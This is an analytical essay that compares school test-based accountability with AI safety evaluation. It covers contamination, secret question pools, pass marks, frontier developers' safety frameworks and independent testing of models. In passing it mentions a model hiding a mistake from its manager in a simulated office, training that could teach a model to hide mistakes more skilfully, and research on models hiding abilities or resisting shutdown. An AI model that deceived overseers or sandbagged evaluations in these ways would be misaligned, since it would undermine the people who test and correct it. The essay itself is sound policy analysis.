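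An expiry date would have been useful for SWE-bench Verified, because without one, developers could keep advertising a score that became less meaningful each month. But scores on a replacement test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a model scores 70% on the old test and its successor scores 60% on the new test, the regulator can't tell whether the newer model is weaker or the new test is harder. Running both models on both tests for a while would show which, as long as the developer keeps the old model available.

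### When training toward a safety test is the right response

Training a model to do better on a safety test may be what the regulator wants. If a model helps with 50 of 200 dangerous requests, its developer should train it to refuse requests like them. A regulator that treated every such improvement as cheating would penalise developers for making their models safer.

A higher score shows real improvement only if the model also does better on requests outside the test. Suppose the developer trains the model and it now refuses 196 of the 200 requests instead of 150. The regulator then asks other experts to write 200 new requests of similar difficulty, and the old version refuses 150 of them. If the new version refuses 190, the training has made the model safer in general, but if it refuses only 156, most of the improvement was limited to the original test.

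The outcome depends largely on what the developer trains on. Training only on the 50 failed requests may fix little else, so the developer should first work out why the model failed. Perhaps the model refused plain requests but complied when the user claimed to be writing a novel. The developer could then train on many kinds of fictional framing, in several languages and over long conversations, and include harmless requests for fiction so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too.

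Tests of character are harder to train for safely. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model in a simulated office hides a mistake from its manager. Training on that scenario could make the model more honest, but it could also teach the model to be honest only in simulated offices, or to hide mistakes more skilfully. When a test shows a problem like this, the developer should keep some scenarios out of training and use them to check what the model has learned.

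### Secret questions

The simplest defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that secrecy can also lead developers to prepare for a wider range of tasks. A developer has no reason to work on anything outside a fixed, published list, but if the evaluator draws tasks at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be on it. That can include dangers the evaluator has never thought of, provided the developer believes they might come up.

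One cost is noise. Suppose a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over 4 randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about 10 points, while an average over 100 will be off by about 2. But a test with more tasks also gives more away. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much damage leaks can do over time:

share of the maximum damage = tasks revealed so far ÷ (tasks revealed so far + all tasks that matter)

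If 1,000 tasks matter and the evaluator reveals 4 in each round, the limit after 20 rounds is 80 ÷ 1,080, or 7%. If it reveals 100 in each round, the limit is 2,000 ÷ 3,000, or 67%. These figures assume that the developer starts with an accurate idea of what matters, which may be optimistic. Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task rather than draw from the same list indefinitely.

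Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. Outsiders could not have examined the flawed checks in SWE-bench Verified if its problems had been private. Wohnig and colleagues warn that private tests give control to whoever runs them, who alone chooses the questions and decides who may take the test. Questions also stay secret only if the developer can't record them, and if the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to read them all afterwards.

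### Large pools and varied formats

Another approach is to have so many questions that learning them all amounts to learning the subject. The economist Eric Hanushek suggested in 2009 that states could publish such a pool in advance, because teaching to the test would then be productive. *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the idea with multiplication. Teachers can drill two answers if the test is always 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, but they have to teach the whole table up to 10 × 10 if the questions are drawn from it at random. The post also suggests sorting the questions by difficulty and drawing a fixed number from each group, so that one year's pupils don't get 1 × 1 while the next year's get 7 × 8.

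Commenters on the post objected that good questions are expensive to write, and that a written test can't easily measure skills like conversation in Spanish. A more serious problem for AI is that a published pool is much less safe than it is for schools. A child can't memorise 100,000 worked problems and is better off learning the method, but a model may be able to memorise many of them.

A regulator could instead write a program that creates new tasks, such as a simulated company network with different computers, passwords and weaknesses each time. The developer could know exactly how the program works and still have no answers to memorise. But the tasks would share whatever assumptions its programmers made, so a developer could train on a million of them and produce a model that does well only on networks of that type. The regulator would also need some tasks written by people.

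Varying the format addresses coaching more directly. An evaluator might test the same knowledge with a multiple-choice question, a short explanation and a step in a longer task. Changing the format is easy when a computer gives the test, but it makes scores less comparable. Koretz expects that more varied school tests would make rankings less stable from year to year. He thinks this may be an acceptable tradeoff, because the stability of a predictable test is partly an illusion.

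The economist Derek Neal proposed avoiding that drawback by giving pupils two tests. An unpredictable one would decide the consequences for schools, and a conventional one with no stakes would track progress over time. Koretz saw several difficulties, including that testing time would roughly double and that pupils might not try on a test that mattered only to their teachers. Both objections are weaker for AI, because a second test takes computing time rather than lesson time and a model does not get tired of tests. Using two tests also fits with *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability* (2017), an extract from a book by Koretz in American Educator, which argues that one test can't serve every purpose.

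### Tests worth preparing for

The most ambitious remedy is to make the test so much like the real task that preparing for it is useful in itself. Pupils could design an experiment or write a long essay. An AI model could find and fix a weakness in a large piece of software, with experts judging whether the repair works and whether it has broken anything else.

Such tasks are expensive to write and mark, and graders may disagree. They also take longer, so a test can include fewer of them and covers less of the domain. Even ten excellent long tasks may leave most of a model's dangerous abilities untested. The tasks can also be predictable, and a school that knows every test will include an experiment with plants can drill pupils in writing reports about plants.

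According to American Educator, supporters of school accountability repeatedly promised that the next, improved test would stop bad test preparation. It never did, and Koretz blames the way officials used the tests more than the tests themselves. AI regulators can expect a similar result if they pair a realistic test with heavy penalties and then leave it unchanged for years.

An evaluator could reasonably use many cheap, automatically generated tasks to cover the domain, and a smaller number of realistic tasks to check whether results on the generated ones carry over. The evaluator would replace some of each in every round. This would cost more than reusing a public benchmark, but the companies that build the most capable models already spend heavily on training and testing them.

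### What a regulator should publish

A developer that could be fined or barred from releasing a model because of a test has a fair claim to know what the test covers. The regulator can publish the domain, the kinds of task, the scoring rules and some sample questions without revealing the real ones. It should also let the developer challenge a result, because a test can mark correct work as wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a correct repair could fail because it used the wrong name for a function.

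Wohnig and colleagues propose a way to keep test questions secret while still letting outsiders check them later. The evaluator publishes a digital fingerprint of each question before the test but keeps the questions themselves hidden until then. After the test, it releases some of the questions and never counts them towards a score again. Anyone can then look for errors in the released questions and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody altered them.

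This would not work for every subject. Good questions about building biological weapons could help someone build one, so the regulator could never release them. It could instead let a few outside experts with security clearances inspect the questions and publish their opinion of the test's quality.

Most current law does not address this problem, because California, New York and Illinois let developers choose their own tests. A developer can keep its questions from the staff who train its models, but others at the company will still know them. Questions that no one at the company has seen would have to come from outside evaluators or from government bodies such as CAISI and the EU's AI Office.

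## Setting the pass mark

Pass marks caused two problems in schools. Teachers concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark, and some states, which set their own pass marks, seem to have lowered them.

### Extra help for pupils near the line

If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, extra teaching helps the rating only when it turns a fail into a pass. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, describe this with a simple model:

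score = ability + extra teaching + luck

The school weighs the cost of extra teaching against the penalties it faces when pupils fail. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60, luck typically moves a score by 5 points, and a term of extra teaching adds 4 points.

| Expected score without help | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0% | 0% |
| 57 | 27% | 58% |
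| 80 | 100% | 100% |

All three pupils would learn equally from the help, but only the one expected to score 57 would improve the school's pass rate. A different pass mark would change who gets the help. With a mark of 40, help would raise the weakest pupil's chance of passing from 16% to 42%. With a mark of 75, the school would raise its pass rate most by helping its strongest pupil. A demanding standard can therefore leave more weak pupils without extra help.

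Neal and Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago, where the Illinois state test went from low stakes to high stakes in a single year. They used the scores of pupils who took the test in third grade in 1999 and in fifth grade in 2001, before the law, to work out what fifth-grade score to expect from a given third-grade score. They then predicted the scores of the next year's fifth graders, who took the test in 2002 just after Bush signed the law, and compared the predictions with their actual scores.

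Neal and Schanzenbach divided the pupils into ten groups by third-grade score, from lowest to highest. The third to ninth groups all did better than predicted. The sixth group gained most, by just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in mathematics. The two weakest groups did not gain, and the very weakest scored about 0.04 standard deviations lower than predicted in mathematics. Pupils in those two groups had had less than a 10% chance of reaching the pass mark. The pattern did not appear when Neal and Schanzenbach compared two later years in which the law already applied.

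An earlier reform in Chicago suggests that a lower mark can help weaker pupils. From 1997, sixth graders had to attend summer school unless they reached a fairly low pass mark, and even the weakest tenth had almost a 20% chance of reaching it in each subject. Sixth graders gained more than fifth graders at every level of ability, with some sign of gains even in the weakest tenth. But the pupils wanted to avoid summer school, so the gains may not have come only from their teachers.

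Neal and Schanzenbach did not observe teaching directly, and a new curriculum that suited average pupils could have produced similar results. However, they cite a Washington Post report on a school in Rockville, Maryland, where a staff member said the principal had told teachers to "cross off the kids who would never pass".

Other researchers disagree about how common this was. Matthew Springer found no sign of it in one state, but Neal told Education Week that the study had no data from before the law for comparison. Ballou and Springer (2009) later studied more than 2 million pupils in seven states, comparing years when a pupil's grade counted towards the school's result with years when it did not. They found the expected trade-off between pupils near the line and the rest, but the effect on any one pupil was not large.

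Even the pupils who got the extra attention may have learned less than their scores suggest. *Measure for Measure* (Jennings and Sohn, 2014) used four years of results from Houston, where pupils took both a high-stakes test and a low-stakes one. According to a summary by The Society Pages, fewer pupils passed the high-stakes mathematics test than the reading test. In mathematics, stronger pupils improved and weaker ones fell back, while in reading the reverse happened. One would expect this if teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark in each subject. The gap between strong and weak pupils did not change in these ways on the low-stakes tests, which covered similar skills. Jennings and Sohn concluded that teachers had stressed test-specific skills with pupils near the mark.

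### Putting every state's pass mark on one scale

A state can also raise its pass rate by lowering the mark. To compare marks across states and years, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, places each one on the NAEP scale. NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026) gives the method:

1. Take a school that took part in NAEP and find the share of its pupils who met the state's standard, say 70%.
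2. Find the NAEP score that 70% of the school's pupils reached, say 241.
3. Do the same for every other NAEP school in the state and combine the results.

The result is the state's "NAEP equivalent score". The statisticians also check how accurately this score reproduces each school's pass rate, and they attach a warning if the state test and NAEP seem to measure very different things.

Suppose 60% of a state's pupils passed in 2005 and the equivalent score was 220. If 75% pass in 2007 and NAEP results have not changed, the equivalent score falls to about 205, because more pupils can reach 205 than 220.

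Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, compared states' proficiency standards in 2005 and 2007 across two grades and two subjects. In 58 cases, a state had substantially changed its test. The standard became less rigorous in 26 of these cases, became more rigorous in 12, and did not clearly change in 20. Viadero (2009), in *NCES Finds States Lowered ‘Proficiency’ Bar*, reported that the eighth-grade mathematics standard fell in 16 states and rose in 4, including states that had kept the same test.

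Mark Schneider, a former head of NCES, thought many states were lowering their standards because every pupil was supposed to be proficient by 2014. Wyoming's standard fell in both subjects and both grades, but officials there said the state had simply replaced its test. They said the old test had a high standard but no consequences for schools, and that teachers had helped to set the new standard at grade level.

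A state's pass mark can also fall on the NAEP scale even if officials don't change it. If schools coach pupils for the state test, more pupils pass it while their NAEP scores stay the same, and the mark's NAEP equivalent drops. Andrew Ho of Harvard told Viadero that most states had not changed their cut scores, and that results on one test were changing faster than on the other. He also warned that the comparison is misleading if the two tests measure different things. The figures show that passing often became easier relative to NAEP, but not that officials in 26 states deliberately made it easier.

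### Later rises and recent cuts

Most states that changed their tests between 2007 and 2009 became stricter. In *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, Bandeira de Mello (2011) found that marks rose in 21 of 34 cases and fell in 5. This suggests that the deadline was not the main cause of the earlier falls, since marks should then have kept falling as 2014 approached.

States kept raising their pass marks for years. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) reports that 26 of 48 states had a fourth-grade reading standard below NAEP's Basic level in 2013, and only two did in 2022. Raising a mark could be slow. Texas had been planning higher cut scores since 2011–12 but put them off until 2015–16 (Education Week, 2016).

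Several states have since lowered their marks. Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) lists Wisconsin, Oklahoma, Alaska and New York. In 2022, the eighth-grade mathematics standards of Wisconsin, Oklahoma and Alaska matched NAEP's Proficient level. In preliminary 2024 figures from NCES, all three were at Basic.

Oklahoma's change was the least successful. The share of third graders proficient in reading rose from 29% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, according to the Kansas Policy Institute, an advocacy group that opposes lower standards. After months of protest, a state commission restored the old standard for 2025. Palmer reported in Oklahoma Watch that most 2025 scores were about the same as in 2023, which suggests that nearly all of the 2024 jump came from the new mark.

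Illinois had a better case for a lower mark. Chalkbeat's *Illinois lowers state test proficiency cut scores in math, English language arts* (2025) reports that the state lowered its marks in those subjects and raised them in science. The state superintendent said the old marks had wrongly classed college-ready pupils as not ready. In 2022, the Illinois mark for eighth-grade reading was 285 on the NAEP scale, above NAEP's Proficient level of 281, while Virginia's was 238, below NAEP's Basic level.

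Virginia, by contrast, is trying to raise its passing score, which is 400 out of 600. In September 2025 its board voted to raise the score in reading to between 444 and 479, depending on the grade, according to Cardinal News' *State to raise minimum passing scores for SOL tests* (2025). Two months later the board postponed the change by a school year and spread it over four years, as WYDaily's *Higher SOL Cut Scores Coming, But Not This Year, Virginia Board Says* (2025) reported. WTOP News' *After criticism, Va. proposes two-year delay in raising school standards* (2026) describes a proposal to delay it again.

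A state that changes its pass mark can still let people compare results across years. When Kansas changed its mark in 2025, officials denied that this reduced rigour and promised a table for converting between old and new scores, according to the state's education department (KSDE). Chalkbeat's *Illinois proposes lowering scores students need to be deemed proficient* (2025) reported that Illinois refused to publish results under its old marks. Parents there could not tell how much of any rise came from the new marks.

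When a pass mark is set also matters. In November 2026, Pennsylvania's board voted 9 to 5 to reject new cut scores for tests that about 900,000 pupils had taken that spring. The state expected the new cut scores to put more of those pupils in the "advanced" category. Redelmeier (2026), in *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores*, reports that members objected to the rushed process and to using a year of technical problems as the new baseline.

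### The thresholds AI developers set for themselves

AI developers mostly describe their thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

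The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four described capabilities or uses | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk |
| What crossing one means | The company applies the safeguards in its own plan; it only recommends the stricter ones, for the whole industry | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too | No general release until the company accepts a written case that the model is safe enough |
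| Who decides | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |

Each company can also rewrite its own framework without outside approval.

### What the companies have changed

Much of the apparent drop in OpenAI's standard in its April 2025 revision comes from a change in what the risk labels mean. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas its previous limit had been "medium". But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them.

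Another change did loosen the standard. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This might add little danger if the rival's model was just as capable and easy to get, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone's standard.

The same revision added new areas of research, such as whether a model can hide its abilities or resist being shut down. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it needed "safeguards we can rely on" because AI would soon be able to cause severe harm. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold for cyberattacks for requiring a model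 to automate them, since AI could make human hackers far more effective before then.

OpenAI also moved political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code, which requires it to examine that risk anyway.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), in March 2025 it added a threshold for weapons development and split its threshold for AI research in two, which made the policy more precise. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to no longer require protecting models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it released its first model under that standard later the same month, and a school board that changed its rules so close to a test would be questioned about the timing.

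The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

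thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that the old policy had read as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change. The critics are right that this was a weaker promise. The new version did add regular public risk reports, and in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risks are too high.

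Companies sometimes apply a threshold against their own interests. OpenAI has said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities under its framework, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

### What crowding would look like in AI

A developer could neglect its hardest safety problems, as some teachers neglected their weakest pupils. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in 18 of 20 categories. A model passes in 16, refuses 93% in two others, and refuses 40% in the last two. The developer will probably work on the two at 93% and ignore the two at 40%, even if those involve the worst dangers. Requiring a pass in all 20 categories would remove this incentive. Schools could not realistically get every pupil to pass, but a developer can delay a release until its model passes in every category.

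That rule gives the developer no reason to improve once the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, although a model that refuses 99.9% answers a fiftieth as many. A regulator might notice many published scores of 95% or 96% and very few of 93% or 94%, but with so few companies, it would learn more from the results of several versions of each model. If a developer stopped working on a category as soon as the model passed, it was probably aiming for the pass mark.

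Houston's results suggest another check. If refusals improve most in categories that were just below the pass mark, but the model handles new requests in those categories no better than before, the developer has probably fixed only the model's responses to the test questions.

### One line for a risk that grows by degrees

A model that completes 61% of the steps in a cyberattack is hardly more dangerous than one that completes 59%, but if the threshold is 60%, only the first needs new safeguards. Testing can't reliably distinguish the two models either. With 200 independent tasks, a score near 60% is typically off by about 3.5 points through chance alone.

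The same difficulty arises when thresholds are defined in words. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it still wrote a report on the model's risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

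Several smaller steps would usually be better than one large one. A developer might add monitoring at 30%, restrict access at 45% and withhold the model from the public at 60%. A small error would then matter less, and the developer would gain less by staying just under any one threshold. Some states similarly used several thresholds instead of one under No Child Left Behind, and Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. However, more steps mean more thresholds to argue about, and some decisions, such as whether to release a model at all, are still yes-or-no.

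### Who should set the mark

A regulator could set one mark for every developer. This would stop companies from lowering their own marks under competitive pressure, which is the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. But public officials also face pressure, as Virginia's delays show. A law could require the regulator to set the mark before testing begins, and to report results under both the old and new marks for a few years after any change.

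A milder option is for the regulator to let developers keep their own pass marks and compare those marks on a common scale, as NCES does for states. The NCES method needs thousands of pupils, and there are only a few advanced models, but a developer can supply versions of a model from different stages of training. Suppose company A adds safeguards when a model scores 60% on its own test, and company B does so at 80% on a different test. The regulator finds the version of each company's model that just reaches that company's threshold, then gives both versions a shared test. If A's version scores 45% and B's scores 30%, B is more cautious, despite its higher threshold. Ho's warning applies here too, because the comparison means little if the companies' tests measure different abilities. The comparison is also impossible if a threshold has no test attached.

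The third option is to set no pass mark and publish full results, such as the success rate on each kind of task with its margin of error. Nobody could then aim for results that just pass, or lower the mark, and readers could see a danger growing before it reached any threshold. But bad results would not require anyone to act, and publishing school results without consequences achieved little in the United States. A regulator could require full results from every developer and keep a fixed mark for the few decisions that need one, such as whether a company may release a model.

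## Deciding who gives and marks the test

Schools often had their own staff give the accountability tests and handle the answer sheets. Some staff changed pupils' answers, and others marked generously when a pupil was close to passing. AI developers are in a similar position, because they run most of the tests of their own models and decide how to score them.

### Finding altered answer sheets

Chicago's public schools gave a multiple-choice exam called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills every May. Schools received the booklets a week or two before the exam. After it, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so they had a legitimate reason to handle completed sheets with an eraser. From 1996, schools with low reading scores went on probation and could face a complete reorganisation.

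In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for classrooms where an adult had cheated. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave from 1993 to 2000, but not the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for erasures and looked for two other signs.

The first was a jump in scores that later vanished. Pupils who have learned more usually keep much of their gain, while pupils whose teacher filled in the answers have nothing extra to bring to the next year's test. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom from 0 to 1 by its pupils' average gain that year, ranked the same pupils' gain the year after, and combined the two:

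jump score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A classroom ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. One ranked 0.50 in both years scores only 0.50.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to predict how likely the pupil was to choose each answer. They then measured four things in every classroom:

- how improbable the most unusual block of identical answers was
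- how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test
- whether that similarity was concentrated in a few questions
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right

In one suspicious classroom, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine difficult questions in a row near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 years' worth of learning in one year, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the year after. The few pupils who did not give those answers made ordinary gains in both years.

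An honest classroom can show both signs by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classrooms showed both than chance would explain. In a group of 1,000 classrooms where 10% have vanishing jumps and 10% have strange answers, about 10 would have both if the signs were unrelated. If 50 have both, about 40 of them probably cheated. The method doesn't identify which 40, but each of the 50 has about an 80% chance of having cheated. In the real data, vanishing jumps were far more common in the few percent of classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Among the other classrooms, they were about equally common however suspicious the answers were.

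Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that adults cheated in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4% to 5% of those studied. They call this a minimum because they did not try to count teachers who gave extra time or filled in blanks with random letters. The method also missed many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. They found that cheating rose sharply after the 1996 reforms in classrooms with many weak pupils, but not in the others.

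### The supervised retest

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so they had to rely on that year's score gains and answer patterns. Three to four weeks after the official test, trained school district staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets closely.

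The table shows how average reading scores changed between the official test and the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

| Why the classroom was chosen | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation | −6.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | Slight rise |
| Random choice (reading and mathematics combined) | −2.3 |

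The last two groups make the result convincing, because if pupils had tried less hard on a retest they knew would not affect them, scores should have dropped in every group. The mathematics results were similar but less clear-cut. Both groups with suspicious answers lost more than 10 points, while the classrooms with large gains and normal answers lost 3.3.

The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. It had already been retesting about 100 classrooms a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to discipline. Even in 2002 the budget covered only 120 classrooms, and a few principals and parents refused to allow a retest. The retesting that year also helped honest teachers by confirming that their pupils' large gains were real.

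The best-known American case was the scandal over tests taken in Atlanta in 2009. Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, writes that the school system and principals put intense pressure on teachers, and that teachers in several struggling schools systematically changed pupils' multiple-choice answers. A jury later convicted some teachers and administrators of racketeering, according to IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement*.

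### Generous marking in New York

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents, were easier to manipulate because they included essays and other written answers. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked them. Pupils needed 65 out of 100 in five subjects for a standard diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lesser one. In mathematics and science, the state told schools to re-mark papers that scored from 60 to 64, but not those that scored just above 65.

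In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They counted how many exams received each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out scores close to the pass marks of 55 and 65. They used the curve to estimate how many exams would have received those scores if the pass marks had made no difference. Far fewer exams than estimated scored just below each pass mark, and far more scored at or just above it. Andrews reports that pupils taking the history exam were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64.

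Dee and colleagues estimated from the size of the gap and the spike that teachers had lifted about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or 6% of all exams. A single extra mark on an English essay typically added four points to the final score, enough to turn a 62 into a 66. Tests for younger pupils in the same city also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and there was no such gap in their scores.

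The evidence doesn't support blaming school accountability for the lifted scores. Teachers lifted 60% of the near misses in 2001 and 2002, before No Child Left Behind and the city's own school ratings, and 42% after both were in place. Schools that had missed their federal targets lifted scores no more than schools that had met them. In a randomised experiment that paid schools bonuses partly for Regents results, the schools that could earn a bonus lifted slightly fewer scores than the others. Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Teachers were less likely to lift the scores of pupils with poor records of behaviour or attendance.

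The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice in February 2011, using scores obtained through a freedom of information request. A state official then admitted that the odd pattern had been known for some time. That May the state banned schools from re-marking papers, and the city later moved marking to central sites where teachers graded papers from other schools. Some schools tried central marking a year before the rest, so the two groups can be compared. The table shows the share of near misses that markers raised over the 65 cutoff each June.

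| Year | Schools that switched early | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, second marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | About 0% | About 0% |

The ban removed most of the problem, and central marking removed the rest. No school tried central marking alone, so nobody knows whether it would have worked as well without the ban.

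Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to work out who had gained and lost from the generous marking. They compared pupils who scored near the line before and after 2011, using pupils with higher scores to allow for other changes over those years. Having a score lifted raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. Pupils who failed usually studied the subject again and retook the exam, and some then did much better. Those who got a generous 65 moved on without learning the basics properly.

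Outside markers can produce the same distortion if they follow a one-sided rule. In England, an external agency marked the end-of-primary-school tests, and markers didn't know the pass marks while they worked. But until 2007, the agency rechecked every paper that fell up to three points short of a pass mark, and never rechecked papers that had just passed. IZA World of Labor shows an excess of about three percentage points in the share of English scores just above the highest pass mark in 2007. The excess fell to less than one percentage point in 2008, after the government ended these rechecks.

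### Changing only how the test is given

Chicago and New York changed several things at once, but Italy changed little besides who was in the room. In 2010 the national testing agency, INVALSI, sent outside examiners to about 2,000 randomly chosen classes among the roughly 30,000 taking its primary school tests. The examiners, many of them retired teachers, watched the pupils and then copied their answers onto the official forms. In other classes, teachers from the school did both jobs.

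Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won’t Play*, found that the share of correct answers was 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower in classes with an examiner present than in schools without one, depending on grade and subject. Other classes in the visited schools also scored 0.8 to 1.2 points lower, although they had no examiner in the room. Bertoni and colleagues argue that most of the drop came from less cheating by pupils or teachers, though a stranger might also make children nervous.

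The Italian results were distorted even though the tests carried no formal rewards or penalties, so low stakes do not guarantee honest results. The distortion was large enough to mislead the government. Southern primary schools did better than northern ones on the national test but worse on international tests, and the examiners' effect on scores was larger in the south.

Indonesia changed the test itself after teachers and pupils in many schools had shared answers during national exams. From 2015 the government gradually introduced computer-based tests. These drew questions from a server so that each pupil had a unique version (RISE Indonesia, 2020). *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, by Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, compares schools that switched at different times. According to the published abstract (2024), scores fell by 0.5 standard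 deviations, about twice the amount by which Dee and Jacob estimate No Child Left Behind raised fourth-grade mathematics scores.

The government didn't choose the schools at random, so this evidence is a little weaker than Italy's. But an earlier version of the study, *From Cheating to Learning* by Suryadarma, Pradhan and colleagues, found that cheating also declined in schools still using paper when more neighbouring schools switched to computers. Scores recovered within two years of the change, according to the working paper's abstract. Pupils may have started studying more once they could no longer copy, though getting used to the computers could also have helped.

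### Who can test an AI model

A developer can test its own model, hire an outside evaluator or let a government body do it. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| | Developer's own staff | Hired evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Usually the developer | Law, or an agreement with the developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Usually the public |
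| Access | Potentially everything, including early versions | Whatever the contract allows | In the US, mostly what the developer agrees to; in the EU, the AI Office can demand the model and its source code |
| Time | From the start of training | Often a short period before release | Up to 30 days before release under the US framework; in the EU, also after release |
| Who decides what to publish | Developer | Depends on the contract | Government |

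An AI evaluator hired by a developer is in a weaker position than the Italian examiners, because it may lose its next contract if its findings embarrass the developer. INVALSI and the regional school authorities chose the examiners, so a school that disliked one could not hire a friendlier one the next year. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's fee, but it still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release.

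Access and time affect the result as much as independence does. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may see it refuse 190 of 200 hacking tasks and learn little about whether it could do them. With the safeguards off, the same model might complete 120. An evaluator with ten days might need six to get their tools working with the model, so a low score would partly reflect how little time was left for testing.

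A contract that lets the developer approve the evaluator's report can also make a thorough test useless to the public. The developer might publish the reassuring findings and hold back the rest. Government testing doesn't necessarily solve this, since officials can keep results secret too. A better contract would let the developer remove only dangerous details and trade secrets, and let the evaluator publicly object to a cut.

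### Illinois's auditors and New York's proposed verifiers

Illinois has written some of these protections into law, though its auditors will check whether developers kept their promises rather than test models. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly prohibits shared financial interests and fees tied to the findings. It also requires the report to describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor to sign it.

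These rules still leave the auditor with a reason to please its client. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. The developer must pay for this year's audit whatever the auditor finds, but it can choose another firm next year, and the auditor would then lose next year's $2 million. The act does not require developers to change auditors regularly or to explain why they have dropped one. It also does not stop an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer later.

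The developer can require the auditor to read its materials on site and can limit note-taking and copying. These restrictions are a sensible precaution against leaks, but they could make a complicated audit slow and hard for anyone else to check.

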